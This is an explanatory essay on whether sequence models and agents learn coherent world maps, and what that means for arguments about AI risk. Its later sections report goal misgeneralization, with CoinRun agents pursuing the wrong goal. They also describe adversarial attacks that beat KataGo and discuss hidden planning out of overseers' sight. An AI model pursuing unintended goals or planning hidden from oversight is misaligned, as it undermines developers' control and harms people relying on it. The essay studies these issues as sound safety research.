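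The two kinds of data also contain different transitions. A shortest route never includes a turn away from the destination, so a model trained on such routes gets no examples of what to do after one, while random walks contain many such turns. In Othello, strong players avoid many legal moves, so a model of expert play gains little by learning that a bad move is legal. In random play, any legal move can occur, so a model can predict well only by giving each of them some probability.

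The amount of data differs too. The random-walk routes contain about 40 times as many tokens as the plain shortest paths, and there are about 140 times as many random Othello games as championship games. In the taxi experiments, the noisy-shortest-path model's poor map suggested that quantity alone is not the explanation. The Othello experiments have no such control. In chess, 16 million human games were enough for a model to learn a usable representation of the board, but those games came from players of very different strengths, so they include many moves that a champion would avoid.

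Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, trained each of their models on a million examples. Each example used a four-by-four grid with new two-letter names for its squares, so a model had to build its map from the prompt. One model learned to continue random walks of 120 steps. A second read a walk that visited all 16 squares once, then had to give a shortest route between two of them. A third started as a copy of the second and was trained further to give shortest routes after reading random walks of 10 to 50 steps.

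The random-walk model predicted the next step correctly 98.3% of the time on five-by-five grids, which it had never seen. The second model was perfect on its own task but solved only 3.6% of routes straight across a five-by-five grid, and none when the walk in the prompt had a different length. The third solved 42.2% of routes on the larger grid.

To learn how the models tracked position, the researchers erased the internal activity for all earlier direction words, such as "EAST", at the input to one layer at a time. The random-walk model, which had to complete loops of 4 to 12 steps, nearly always failed when the erasure was in the early layers. It always succeeded when the erasure was at layer 8 of 12 or later, so by then it had evidently moved the information elsewhere. The two shortest-route models improved only gradually across the layers and depended on the direction words in every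 layer. Further training on random walks had made the third model more flexible without changing this dependence.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data either. The random-walk model received a training signal at each of its 120 steps, while the others received one only for their answers, which averaged about four squares. The task and the amount of feedback could explain part of the difference.

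### Predicting the next internal state

A transformer can look back at every earlier token each time it makes a prediction, so it doesn't need to keep a complete summary of the situation at any one step. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh et al., November 2025) adds a training objective that rewards such a summary.

1. The transformer reads the sequence as usual. After each token, its last layer produces a hidden state *hₜ*, from which it predicts the next token.
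2. A small second network *g* receives only this hidden state and the token that comes next, *xₜ₊₁*. From these it predicts the next hidden state, *ĥₜ₊₁ = g(hₜ, xₜ₊₁)*.
3. Training compares this prediction with the hidden state that the transformer actually produces, and adjusts both networks to reduce the difference.
4. The second network can continue from its own predictions. In the taxi experiment it predicted eight steps ahead.
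5. After training, the transformer works without the second network.

For a single step ahead, the loss is

*L = L_token + λ₁ D(hₜ₊₁, ĥₜ₊₁) + λ₂ KL(pₜ₊₁ ‖ p̂ₜ₊₁)*

*L_token* is the ordinary next-token penalty. *D* measures the distance between the actual and predicted hidden states. The last term measures how much the token probabilities computed from the predicted hidden state (*p̂*) differ from those computed from the actual one (*p*). For the taxis, the weights *λ₁* and *λ₂* were 1 and 0.1. Training treats the actual hidden state as a fixed target because the networks could otherwise reduce *D* by making all hidden states alike.

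The new terms penalize a model that records only legal moves. Suppose the hidden state recorded only that the taxi can go north or east. Many intersections have these exits, and going north from each leads somewhere different, so *g* could not predict the next hidden state. *g* can predict it only if the current hidden state also identifies the intersection.

Teoh and colleagues prove that if both kinds of prediction are perfect, the hidden state is a belief state, meaning that it contains everything in the history that matters for predicting the future. The model must therefore represent histories with different futures differently. But it doesn't have to represent two routes to the same place the same way, because a hidden state that stored the entire route would also satisfy the theorem. Any pressure to represent them the same way must come from the limited size of the hidden state and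 the simplicity of *g*.

The taxi results are consistent with this. All four models in the table trained on the random walks for six passes.

| Training objective | Valid trips | Compression | Valid trips with 75% random detours | Effective dimensions of the hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 97.0% | 0.65 | 85% | 160 |
| Several tokens, separately | 98.1% | 0.64 | 95% | 58 |
| Several tokens, jointly | 97.1% | 0.32 | 87% | 216 |
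| Next hidden state | 98.7% | 0.71 | 95% | 53 |

Predicting hidden states gave the best compression score, but only by 0.06, and predicting several tokens separately did just as well on detours. Beckmann and colleagues later examined the internals of the hidden-state and next-token models. Their street probes identified the correct next intersection 94.8% of the time in the hidden-state model and 81.9% in the next-token model. The hidden-state model also made fewer position errors (0.24% of steps compared with 0.56%), but it recovered from a smaller share of them (77.4% compared with 91.2%). The two models scored almost the same on their harder detour test, at 78.5% and 77.5%.

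In one experiment, two-layer transformers had to track the order of five items through a series of shuffles. They trained on series of 12 and failed on longer ones, as one would expect from networks with so few layers. But the second network, which helps train the transformer and updates a single state one step at a time, was more than 95% accurate on series of 36.

The new objective has so far shown little sign of a similar benefit for language. Teoh and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of text. The best model trained with the new objective averaged 59.2% on standard multiple-choice tests, compared with 58.8% for ordinary training, but was slightly worse at predicting the next token.

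### Predicting several tokens at once

Multi-token prediction is already common in large language models. *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (Teoh, 2026) lists DeepSeek-V3, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among the models that use it. During training, extra output layers predict tokens further ahead, and developers can use these layers to generate text faster.

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* that multi-token prediction has opposite effects on a model's map. It brings together the representations of histories that lead to the same future, which helps compression, but it can also teach the model steps that don't exist.

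They demonstrate the second effect with a tiny linear model that learns two paths, A to C to E and B to D to E. A model trained to predict only one step ahead learns just the four steps it has seen. If it must also predict two steps ahead, it has to predict E from A. Because both C and D lead to E, strengthening a link from A to D also reduces the error, so training strengthens that link even though neither path contains it.

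Transformers trained on artificial street networks assigned slightly more probability to illegal moves when they were trained to predict four tokens instead of only the next one. The average probability of an illegal shortcut rose from 0.002% to 0.013%, and the total probability of legal moves fell from 99.8% to 98.9%. This drop matters more on long routes, because a single illegal move makes the whole route invalid.

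Zhong and colleagues' remedy, which resembles next-latent prediction, trains the representations used for distant tokens to match the hidden states the model reaches when it reads the real intermediate steps. They tested it on the shortest-path taxi routes.

| Training objective | Compression | Distinction: precision | Distinction: recall | Valid trips with 1% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
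| Next token | 0.108 | 0.357 | 0.210 | 69.2% |
| Eight tokens | 0.114 | 0.293 | 0.182 | 71.6% |
| Eight tokens, with the remedy | 0.143 | 0.285 | 0.201 | 73.3% |

Zhong and colleagues' claim that the remedy preserves or improves distinction precision is true when the model predicts four tokens. When it predicts eight, precision is slightly lower than without the remedy and well below that of ordinary training. The gains in compression and detours over ordinary training are only about twice the statistical uncertainty.

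They are also very small compared with the effect of the training data. With plain next-token training, the original random-walk model scored 0.50 on compression and completed 99% of trips at the same detour rate. No change of objective has brought a model trained on shortest paths close to those results.

### Input format and context length

In Liu and colleagues' models of planetary orbits, the input format affected the learned map of space more than the size of the network did. With 7,000 coordinate bins, as in the original study, longer token vectors sometimes made the map worse. Reducing the number of bins to 128 greatly improved it. Fewer bins also make positions less exact, so the best number for forecasting depends on the amount of data.

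The best context length depends on how much of the sequence it takes to determine the state. Two positions are enough to determine the state of a planet orbiting a fixed sun, and a longer context let the network fit an ellipse instead of computing the force. On the grids with invented names, a model needs a long walk to learn the layout. Baumgartner and colleagues found that the random-walk model was 100% accurate after two or three steps, when it tended to retrace its last step, which is always legal. Accuracy fell to 71% after about 11 steps and rose above 96% after 30. They interpret the drop as a switch from this simple rule to a map, though part of the drop may be unavoidable, because a short walk doesn't show where the edges of the grid are.

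### Size and training time

The taxi model with 1.5 billion parameters was less reliable than a later next-token model with 88 million, which was also trained on random walks. On rides between random pairs of intersections, the small model avoided illegal moves 96.7% of the time and the large one 91.5%. In the adversarial detour test, the small model completed 77.5% of trips and the large one 63.1%. Both contain a good map, but the small model gets its position wrong about a third as often. The small model also made six passes through its training data, while the large one made one, so the comparison does not show that small models are better.

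Depth seems to matter more than width. The small model has 48 layers, like the large one, but its residual stream is only a quarter as wide. Teoh and colleagues report that adding layers improved performance substantially, while widening them barely helped. This would make sense if tracking a position takes many sequential steps, as it does in Othello.

Training time had a large effect with the random-walk data, as the table shows for the small model that Beckmann and colleagues followed through training. One pass through the data takes about 70,000 steps.

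| Training steps | Intersections with exactly the right legal moves | Intersections identified on at least 90% of visits | Rides without an illegal move | Detour trips completed | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 86.8% | 8.8% | 3.3% | 4.0% | 0.000 |
| 10,000 | 99.4% | 71.1% | 48.5% | 29.0% | 0.081 |
| 45,000 | 99.4% | 97.6% | 87.0% | 59.5% | 0.329 |
| 300,000 | 98.8% | 99.6% | 95.0% | 77.0% | 0.484 |

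By step 10,000, the model distinguished legal from illegal moves almost everywhere, but half of its rides still contained an illegal move. Anyone who stopped the experiment there would have concluded that training on random walks does not produce a reliable navigator.

More training did not help the shortest-path models. Zhong and colleagues trained theirs for 30 passes, and the one with the ordinary objective scored 0.108 on compression, about the same as the original. With very little data, longer training can make the map worse. In Liu and colleagues' smallest experiments, the map of space improved at first, then deteriorated as the network began to memorise its examples.

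### Why low prediction error leaves room for a bad map

The training loss is an average, so errors in rare states barely affect it. States that are both late in a ride and far from the destination make up about 0.1% of the states in ordinary random walks. Suppose a model gives the correct turn half the probability it should in all of these states. The loss in those states rises by 0.69, but the average loss rises by only 0.0007. Even a perfect model has a loss of 0.69 at an intersection with two equally likely exits, so correcting the error would reduce the average loss by about 0.1%. Yet more than half of TaxiGPT's failures on rides between random pairs of locations happened in such states. Beckmann and colleagues suggest including more of these states in the training data, which would directly test this explanation.

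Errors about the current state can also leave the next prediction unaffected, as in Othello. In Manhattan, about 43 intersections on average share each set of legal moves, so a model that confuses two of them can still predict the legal next moves correctly. The model is penalized only if the mistake spoils a later prediction, and it can avoid this by recomputing the answer from the earlier turns.

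Training can produce a coherent map, as the random-walk model and OthelloGPT show. When the data is varied enough, a model that confuses two states keeps making errors later on, and a single record of the state becomes the most efficient way to avoid them. Those later errors create the pressure to learn a coherent map, but a nearly perfect average score is a poor measure of how much of that pressure a model has faced.

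### What each kind of test can establish

Behavioural tests such as compression and detours catch failures that would matter to a user but don't identify their cause, and their scores depend heavily on the test cases. The small next-token taxi model scored 0.65 on compression when Teoh and colleagues tested it on trips of up to 50 turns, but 0.523 when Beckmann and colleagues used the original test, which includes longer trips. The large model scored 0.524 on that test after a single pass. So the apparent rise from about 0.5 to 0.65 between the two studies probably comes from the shorter trips, not the longer training.

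Probes can find information that a model doesn't use, and a more accurate probe can be a worse guide to what the model does use, as happened with the shortest-path taxi model. In a starker example from the same model, Beckmann and colleagues statistically adjusted their averages. The adjusted averages read the position correctly 69.6% of the time, more often than the plain ones, but editing the position with them succeeded in only 4.5% of cases, compared with 35.5% for the plain ones.

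A successful intervention is the best evidence that a model uses a representation, but only for the representation and situation that the researchers tested. The teleportation test, for example, covered only intersections one turn from the destination. A failed intervention proves even less. In the steering test on the taxi model trained to predict its next hidden state, the correct next intersection was among the top five only 17.5% of the time, although the street probes usually found it. The artificial prompt may not have suited the way this model works.

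People want a world model to help with new problems, and transfer tests come closest to measuring this. But they measure a model after retraining, so the result also depends on the number of examples, the length of the retraining and which layers change most. Vafa and colleagues conclude from one such test, the inductive bias probe, that the orbit transformer had learned "piecemeal heuristics", but the brief retraining may explain part of the result. Running the probe on TaxiGPT would help separate the effect of the model from that of the retraining. Interventions have already shown that TaxiGPT uses a map, so a low score would point to a problem with the retraining.

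## The argument from incoherent maps to weak goal pursuit

The failures described so far suggest a reassuring argument about AI risk. A plan to do large-scale harm would run into obstacles that were not in the training data, and a system with a bad map should get stuck on them. In numbered steps:

1. Sequence predictors that do well on familiar data can hold incoherent maps.
2. Developers build today's AI agents on such predictors.
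3. To reach a goal past novel obstacles, an agent needs a map that stays accurate there.
4. So these agents would fail at large harmful plans in new circumstances.

The argument isn't valid as it stands, because what predictors can be like doesn't establish what today's agents would do. It needs evidence that the predictors inside today's agents actually have incoherent maps in the domains a harmful plan would involve.

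### From predictors to agents

The taxi models trained on shortest paths establish the first premise, but the random-walk taxi model and OthelloGPT show that it doesn't hold for every predictor. Nobody has examined a large language model closely enough to say which group it resembles.

Unreliable navigation doesn't show that a model's map is incoherent, since Beckmann and colleagues found that it can coexist with a faithful map. A taxi that loses its place fails whether or not its map is good, but the quality of the map affects how easily the failure can be fixed. The taxi models receive only a list of turns, with no information about their current position. An agent that can look around, reread a file or query a database gets much of that information at each step.

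The second premise correctly describes how agents start out, but they also get further training. *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers train AI for robots. Most of the training is passive, using data that people select in advance. A typically much shorter interactive stage may follow, in which the system acts and observes the results. Animals act from the start, and in humans language builds on what they have already learned by acting.

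Interactive training could repair some of the flaws of passive training. The shortest-path taxi models had no training data on what follows a wrong turn. An agent that practises in an environment is trained on the results of its own mistakes. How much this helps presumably depends on how long and varied the practice is. So although agents start out as predictors, the second premise doesn't establish that they keep a predictor's flaws.

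### What a capable agent must know

The roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so that intelligent behaviour could arise without internal representations. A theorem in *General agents contain world models*, by Jonathan Richens and three colleagues at Google DeepMind, limits how far this can be true. It shows that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment works. The theorem makes these assumptions:

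- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any state to any other. Action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′* with a probability *P* that never changes.
- The agent has at least two actions, always sees the current state and does not choose at random.
- A goal is a list of subgoals to achieve in order, or a choice between several such lists. Its depth *n* is the number of subgoals in the longest list.
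- On every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − *δ* times that of the best possible agent. The number *δ* is its maximum failure rate.

The paper's example is a maintenance robot that can either repair a machine through a series of steps or fetch an engineer. To choose well, the robot has to consider how likely each repair step is to work and how likely it is to find an engineer.

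Under these assumptions, the agent's choices reveal every transition probability in its environment, with an error of at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) )

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a ferry runs on 35% of visits to a pier. The agent succeeds if it turns left first and then catches the ferry at most *k* times in 20 visits, or if it turns right first and then catches it more than *k* times. It can't influence the ferry, so its first turn shows which outcome it treats as more likely. For *k* = 6, the chance of more than 6 catches is 58%, so a perfect agent turns right. For *k* = 7, the chance of at most 7 catches is 60%, so it turns left. The switch at 7 gives an estimate of 7/20, or 35%. A less competent agent may switch too early or too late, which is why the error depends on *δ*.

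For a transition with a probability of one half, the bound gives these maximum errors.

| Depth of goals | *δ* = 0 | *δ* = 0.5 | *δ* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| 51 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| 501 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals of depth 501 must therefore encode this probability as accurately as a perfect agent does for goals of depth 51. Long goals thus require accurate knowledge even from an agent that usually fails at them, which supports the third premise, because large harmful plans would presumably have many steps.

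Short-sighted agents are an exception. If every goal has to come true immediately after the first action, even a perfect agent only has to pick the action most likely to work. Its choices don't reveal how likely that action is to work, so they can't be used to bound the transition probabilities.

The assumption about failure rates is demanding, because complete failure on a single goal makes the bound useless. Richens and colleagues therefore tested agents that violated it, in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed some goals completely at every depth tested. The researchers still recovered models of the environment with a low average error, which shrank with depth at about the rate in the theorem. Good average performance was therefore enough to recover a model that was accurate on average, at least in this small environment.

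*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) relaxes several of the assumptions. The original proof uses very complicated goals. The bet on 20 visits has 1,048,576 alternatives when written out as a list of every possible order of ferries caught and missed. Cifuentes needs only two, such as catching the ferry *r* times in a row or missing it *s* times in a row, and gets an error that shrinks faster with depth. The theorem also extends to agents that choose at random, as long as *δ* is below one half. Above that, an agent could satisfy the requirement by tossing a coin for each bet, and we could learn nothing from its choices.

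Cifuentes also extends the result to agents that can't see the full state, but this extension is weaker evidence about real agents than it seems. It applies even when every state looks the same. The goals have no deadline, so an agent that wanders at random will eventually visit every place it needs to, and it can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if speed mattered, and that an agent would not need to know the underlying world if the goals concerned only what it can observe.

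### What a faulty map implies

The argument about AI risk uses the contrapositive of the theorem. If an agent's choices imply a transition probability that is wrong by more than the bound allows, the agent must miss the required success rate on at least one goal. On a street map, the result of every turn is certain, so *P* is 0 or 1 and the bound is zero. If the map implied by the agent's choices has even one wrong street, the agent therefore fails to achieve at least one achievable goal.

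But the theorem doesn't identify which goal that is. The proof needs only a small family of goals, all of them bets like the one about the ferry. An agent could lose one of these bets and still succeed at everything anyone cares about, including a harmful plan. To predict that a particular plan would fail, one would have to know that it relies on the faulty part of the map and that the agent has no alternative.

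The bound also allows large relative errors about rare events. If a transition has a probability of 1%, a perfect agent at depth 51 can be wrong about that probability by up to two percentage points, so it may treat the event as impossible or as three times as likely as it is. Novel obstacles are often rare events, so an agent could be highly competent by the theorem's standard and still know little about them.

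The theorem's "map" is what someone could reconstruct from the agent's choices, rather than an internal representation found by a probe. The theorem doesn't show that the agent uses this map to plan. Richens and colleagues point out that the reconstruction can also miss knowledge, because an agent with an accurate model may plan badly. The random-walk taxi model is a similar case, since its directions imply streets that its internal map does not contain. The theorem assumes the agent knows the current state, so it doesn't cover that model's main problem, losing track of its position.

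### Obstacles that change the map

A closed street raises a further difficulty because it changes the environment, and the theorem covers only new goals in an unchanged environment. An earlier result by Richens and Everitt covers changed environments and shows that an agent able to adapt to enough changes must have learned a causal model, which is a stricter requirement. Suppose a warning light is red whenever a drawbridge is up. To plan routes in the usual city, an agent only needs to know that the two go together. If the light breaks, the agent also needs to know whether the bridge depends on the light.

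This supports the third premise, since novel obstacles demand more knowledge than novel goals do. However, the agent may not need that knowledge when it first meets the obstacle. de Cothi, Nyberg and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation*, tested nine rats and, in virtual reality, 18 people in a square maze with changing barriers. Each of 25 layouts stayed in place for ten trials, and participants had 45 seconds per trial to reach a hidden goal. Both species reached it more often in the last five trials on a layout than in the first five. Some of their routes were nearly optimal on the first trial.

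The researchers compared this behaviour with three kinds of simulated learner.

| Learner | What it stores | After the barriers change |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free | How good each action is in each place | Often gets stuck when the new route leads away from the goal |
| Model-based | A map that it searches for routes | Has to explore extensively, because its map is out of date, but does best overall |
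| Successor representation | Which places usually follow which, and where the reward is | Makes similar errors to the model-free learner at first, but avoids dead ends after a few trials |

The successor representation, which falls between a list of habits and a full planning model, was the best match for 70% of the human trials and 60% of the rat trials. So an agent whose map is wrong when an obstacle appears can still get past it if it can learn from failed attempts. The third premise should therefore require a map that is either accurate already or quick to correct. The success of a harmful plan would depend largely on whether the agent could keep trying after a failure, since some failed attempts would alert people.

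### People in impossible mazes

Humans pursue large plans in unfamiliar circumstances, so the third premise would be weaker if their own maps were incoherent. *Wormholes in virtual space* (Warren, Rothman and colleagues, 2017) reported that people's maps are incoherent in one respect. Participants explored a virtual hedge maze containing eight objects and two "wormholes". Each wormhole instantly moved anyone who entered it 6 or 10 metres across the maze and rotated them by 90 degrees, with no visible break. No flat map can represent such a maze without paths that cross.

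People learned the impossible wormhole maze about as quickly as an ordinary one. When asked to walk from one object to another along the paths, the wormhole group made no errors, and they used a wormhole on 84% of the trips where it offered a shorter route. With other participants, the researchers made the walls disappear after the learning phase and asked them to walk straight to an object. On trips between objects near the wormholes, those who had learned the ordinary maze were off by 4 degrees on average, compared with 37 degrees for those who had learned the wormhole maze.

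These errors were also inconsistent with one another. The direction from the cactus to the bookcase should be the opposite of the direction from the bookcase to the cactus, but for such pairs the two directions were an average of 75 degrees away from being opposite. Nobody in this experiment noticed anything odd about the maze, and only one of 11 people did in a second experiment. Warren and colleagues conclude that people store a "labelled graph", a network of places and paths with rough lengths and angles, and don't fit it into a single coordinate system.

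Such a network is enough for detours. Chrastil and Warren (2014), in *From Cognitive Maps to Cognitive Graphs*, found that the routes and detours people used most often were ones they had not travelled while learning. Muryy and Glennerster (2021), in *Route selection in non-Euclidean virtual environments*, found that people could usually find the shortest route in impossible mazes, although an earlier study had shown that people pointed in badly wrong directions in such mazes. Their choices at junctions in these mazes depended more on which turns had led to a target before.

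Other researchers doubt that people's mental maps are inconsistent. *Metric information in cognitive maps* re-examines the data from the wormhole maze and proposes that people have a distorted but consistent map. McAvan and McNamara (2026), in *Mental Representations of Impossible Non-Euclidean Environments*, had 64 people learn two virtual rooms. For half of them, the rooms overlapped by a metre, which real rooms can't do. This group remembered where the objects were as accurately as the others, with an average error of about a third of a metre. But when they later had to indicate the direction from one object to another, they were off by 45 degrees on average, compared with 17 for the others. The maps they made looked like the ordinary layout, with the rooms side by side. McAvan and McNamara conclude that people had formed a consistent but false map.

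On either account, people can find their way with a map that is wrong in some respect. The comparison with AI models is limited, though, because the error was in the geometry. The wormhole group's sketches included 72% of the paths between neighbouring objects, close to the control group's 81%, and few false ones. Those paths were real for someone walking through the maze, so these people had a largely coherent map of which places connect to which. The shortest-path taxi models are nearly the opposite, with usable information about the direction to the destination but a poor map of the streets.

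Unlike the taxi models, people could also see where they were, and Warren and colleagues suggest that recognising an object resets a walker's sense of position. Such resets may be why nobody noticed the wormholes, and they would also keep errors from building up. The participants were also the more capable of those who started, since about a quarter did not learn their maze in time.

The human evidence narrows the third premise without refuting it. An agent can reach its goals without one consistent model of everything, but it seems to need the connections that its route depends on. When the walls vanished and the task came to depend on geometry, people failed too and didn't realize they were wrong.

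### Today's agents and later ones

Even if every premise held, the conclusion would apply only to current systems. Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment, argued in 2023 that the good behaviour of such systems is very little evidence about how later ones will behave. He takes the classic warnings to be about systems that model the world as humans do, search for actions that will bring about a desired outcome, and can do this planning out of sight. He thinks current language models are not systems of this kind, and that making them larger would not change this. But in his view, the limits that make them safe also keep them from being generally intelligent. Developers are trying to remove those limits, and a change that looks minor might remove the safety too.

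The missing ability in Ruthenis's argument is hidden planning rather than a coherent world model, and the argument is not based on experiments with maps. One objection in the discussion that followed was that an agent might plan in written text and be very capable even if it could not plan internally. Ruthenis conceded that it may have been too strong to claim that current systems provide almost no relevant data, but stood by the main point.

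The taxi experiments give some support to the worry that reassurance can stop being justified without anyone noticing. The model trained on random walks and the model trained on noisy shortest paths differ mainly in their training data, but only the random-walk model handles detours well. A developer who had concluded from the shortest-paths model that such networks can't handle detours would have been wrong as soon as someone changed the training data.

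Katja Grace, the founder of the research group AI Impacts, questions a different step in the case for AI risk, which often assumes that advanced systems will be strongly goal-directed, consistently choosing whatever best serves a fixed set of preferences. She argues that a system can tend to bring about an outcome without taking every opportunity to do so. Her example is a household robot made of a huge number of if-then rules, such as "if body is in hallway, move North". It might tidy a house reliably, but one shouldn't expect it to find strange new ways of tidying or to pursue a tidy house in novel circumstances. She also sees nothing in such a robot that would push it to become more coherent.

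This robot is a heuristic bundle that performs a task, much like the rule predictor on the four-junction square. Grace presents the point as a gap in the argument for AI risk that someone may be able to fill, not as a claim that advanced AI will be like this. She says that economic incentives work both for and against such systems. One reader replied that designers are pressed to build systems that can handle an uncertain environment, since a robot that fails when someone is standing in the kitchen is a poor product. That pressure seems real, but it favours better maps and quicker recovery, which are not the same as more consistent goals.

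The taxi models show that having an accurate map and taking direct routes can be largely separate abilities. The random-walk model wanders on its way to the destination despite its accurate map, while the shortest-path model has a poor map but nearly always takes the most direct route on familiar trips.

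## How systems with faulty maps pursue goals in unfamiliar situations

When conditions change, an agent with a bad map may get stuck and fail harmlessly. It may also detect the problem, correct its map and reach its goal, or it may skilfully pursue something its developers never wanted. The argument for reassurance relies on the first outcome, but researchers have clear examples of all three, mostly from games, where they can make conditions as strange as they like.

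### Superhuman Go programs and rings of stones

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by surrounding it. KataGo, a freely available Go program, is much stronger than the best human players. Unlike a pure sequence predictor, it learned by playing against itself, and it searches through possible continuations before each move. A neural network guides the search by suggesting moves and estimating the chance of winning. The search follows the real rules of Go, so KataGo always computes a move's effect on the board correctly. Its mistakes come from poor estimates of which moves and positions are good.

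Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. This attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. Training it took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attacker loses to amateurs but beats KataGo by luring it into forming a large ring of stones and letting the whole ring be captured.

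| KataGo's search steps per move | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 4,096 | 95.7% |
| 10 million | 72% |

(In the first two rows, KataGo had a patch against an earlier attack that tricked it into ending the game too soon.)

KataGo is already much stronger than any human at 4,096 search steps. More search helps only to a degree, probably because the same network still evaluates the position where each line of search ends. Human experts can carry out the attack themselves, and it also works against other superhuman Go programs.

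Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developer had added examples of the attack to its training, after which KataGo never lost to the original attacker. But when the researchers trained that attacker further against the defended version, the attacker won 92% of games. Another attacker won 91% by exploiting a different weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones.

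The second defence was nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns improving. The final defender reliably beat the attackers from earlier rounds, but a newly trained attacker won 81% of games against it, using less than 5% of the defender's computing power. Replacing KataGo's network with a transformer did not remove the weakness either.

Most of the successful attacks still used a ring. To a person, the variants look similar and are about equally easy to defend against, but the program had to learn them more or less one by one. That pattern is more consistent with a bundle of heuristics than with a general concept of a surrounded ring.

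KataGo meets new positions in nearly every game and plays them superbly. The attackers found the exceptions by practising against a copy that could not learn from its losses. Most obstacles to a real plan would not be chosen to exploit the system's weaknesses, although people trying to stop a harmful system could look for such weaknesses if they had a copy to practise on.

### The coin at the end of the level

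KataGo kept trying to win but lost its ability to do so, whereas agents in the video game CoinRun kept their ability but used it for the wrong thing. The player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, the only source of reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2021) describes agents trained by reinforcement learning, which strengthens actions that lead to reward. The training levels varied, but the coin was always next to the wall at the right end. When the researchers moved it to a random reachable place, the agents still dealt with the obstacles but often missed the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

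The success rate alone does not show whether an agent is seeking the coin. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, because a player running to the right touches many coins by accident. The trained agent's small advantage could come from avoiding monsters and lava. It did not seek out the coin, and carried on past it.

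During training, "get the coin" and "reach the right end" earned the same reward on every level, just as a map and four rules gave the same training loss on the four-junction square. More varied training helped here too. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect them anywhere. However, developers can only vary a feature on purpose if they realise it matters.

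An agent doesn't need a coherent world model to pursue the wrong goal in this way. A rule such as "go right and jump over whatever is in the way" would produce much of the behaviour in CoinRun. In mazes, agents that had always found cheese in the top right corner still went there when the cheese was somewhere else, but a single rule of that kind is a less plausible explanation for this behaviour.

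### Catching mistakes along the way

KataGo's opponents gave it no second chance, and the CoinRun agents received no sign that they had missed anything. Many agents do get feedback, which can make up for a poor map. Suppose an agent makes an error with probability *e* at each step and catches and undoes a fraction *c* of its errors. If errors are independent and any uncaught error ruins the task, its chance of completing *n* steps is

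*(1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ*

With an error rate of 2% per step, this gives the following results.

| Errors caught and undone | 50 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 0.004% |
| Half | 61% | 0.7% |
| Four in five | 82% | 13% |
| Nineteen in twenty | 95% | 61% |

An agent that catches four out of five errors can attempt a task about five times as long with the same chance of success. A better map that cut the error rate from 2% to 0.4% would have the same effect. The random-walk taxi model recovered from about two thirds of its errors even without outside feedback.

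The calculation is optimistic in some ways. An agent can't undo a sent email or a deleted backup, and it can't correct an error it doesn't notice. Errors that share a cause are also not independent. An agent that takes a wrong turn by chance will probably get it right on the next attempt, but KataGo repeatedly falls for the ring because it misjudges the position each time.

### Games without instructions

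ARC-AGI-3 (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) is a set of 135 puzzle games that tests how quickly an agent can correct its map of an unfamiliar world. Each game shows a grid of coloured cells, and the player can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player isn't told the rules or the goal. The designers avoided letters, numbers, familiar symbols and similarities to existing games. Later levels combine mechanics from earlier ones. The designers deliberately made the 110 private games different from the 25 public ones.

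The score for each completed level is roughly

*(human baseline actions / agent's actions)²*

so an agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Trying everything until something works therefore earns very little.

The human baseline for ARC-AGI-3 is more demanding than "100% solvable by humans" suggests. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, in tests on 458 people, every game was solved by at least two. But only 145 of 342 attempts (42%) at the public games reached the end. Each level's baseline is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it, so it excludes everyone who got stuck. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

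The leading models of March 2026 all scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays by two slightly later models, which also scored below 1%. The most common problem was that a model identified what an action did but not how that effect fitted into the game. The models also mistook the games for familiar ones such as Tetris or Frogger. In one game, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions on the false assumption that a click teleported its character. As with legal moves in Manhattan, success on an easy case hid a faulty model. The second level depended on the real mechanic, and Opus 4.7 never recovered.

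Within months, the best models had overcome these problems. The table gives scores from ARC Prize's leaderboard and, for March, from the foundation's paper.

| Date (2026) | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 99.95% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
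| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

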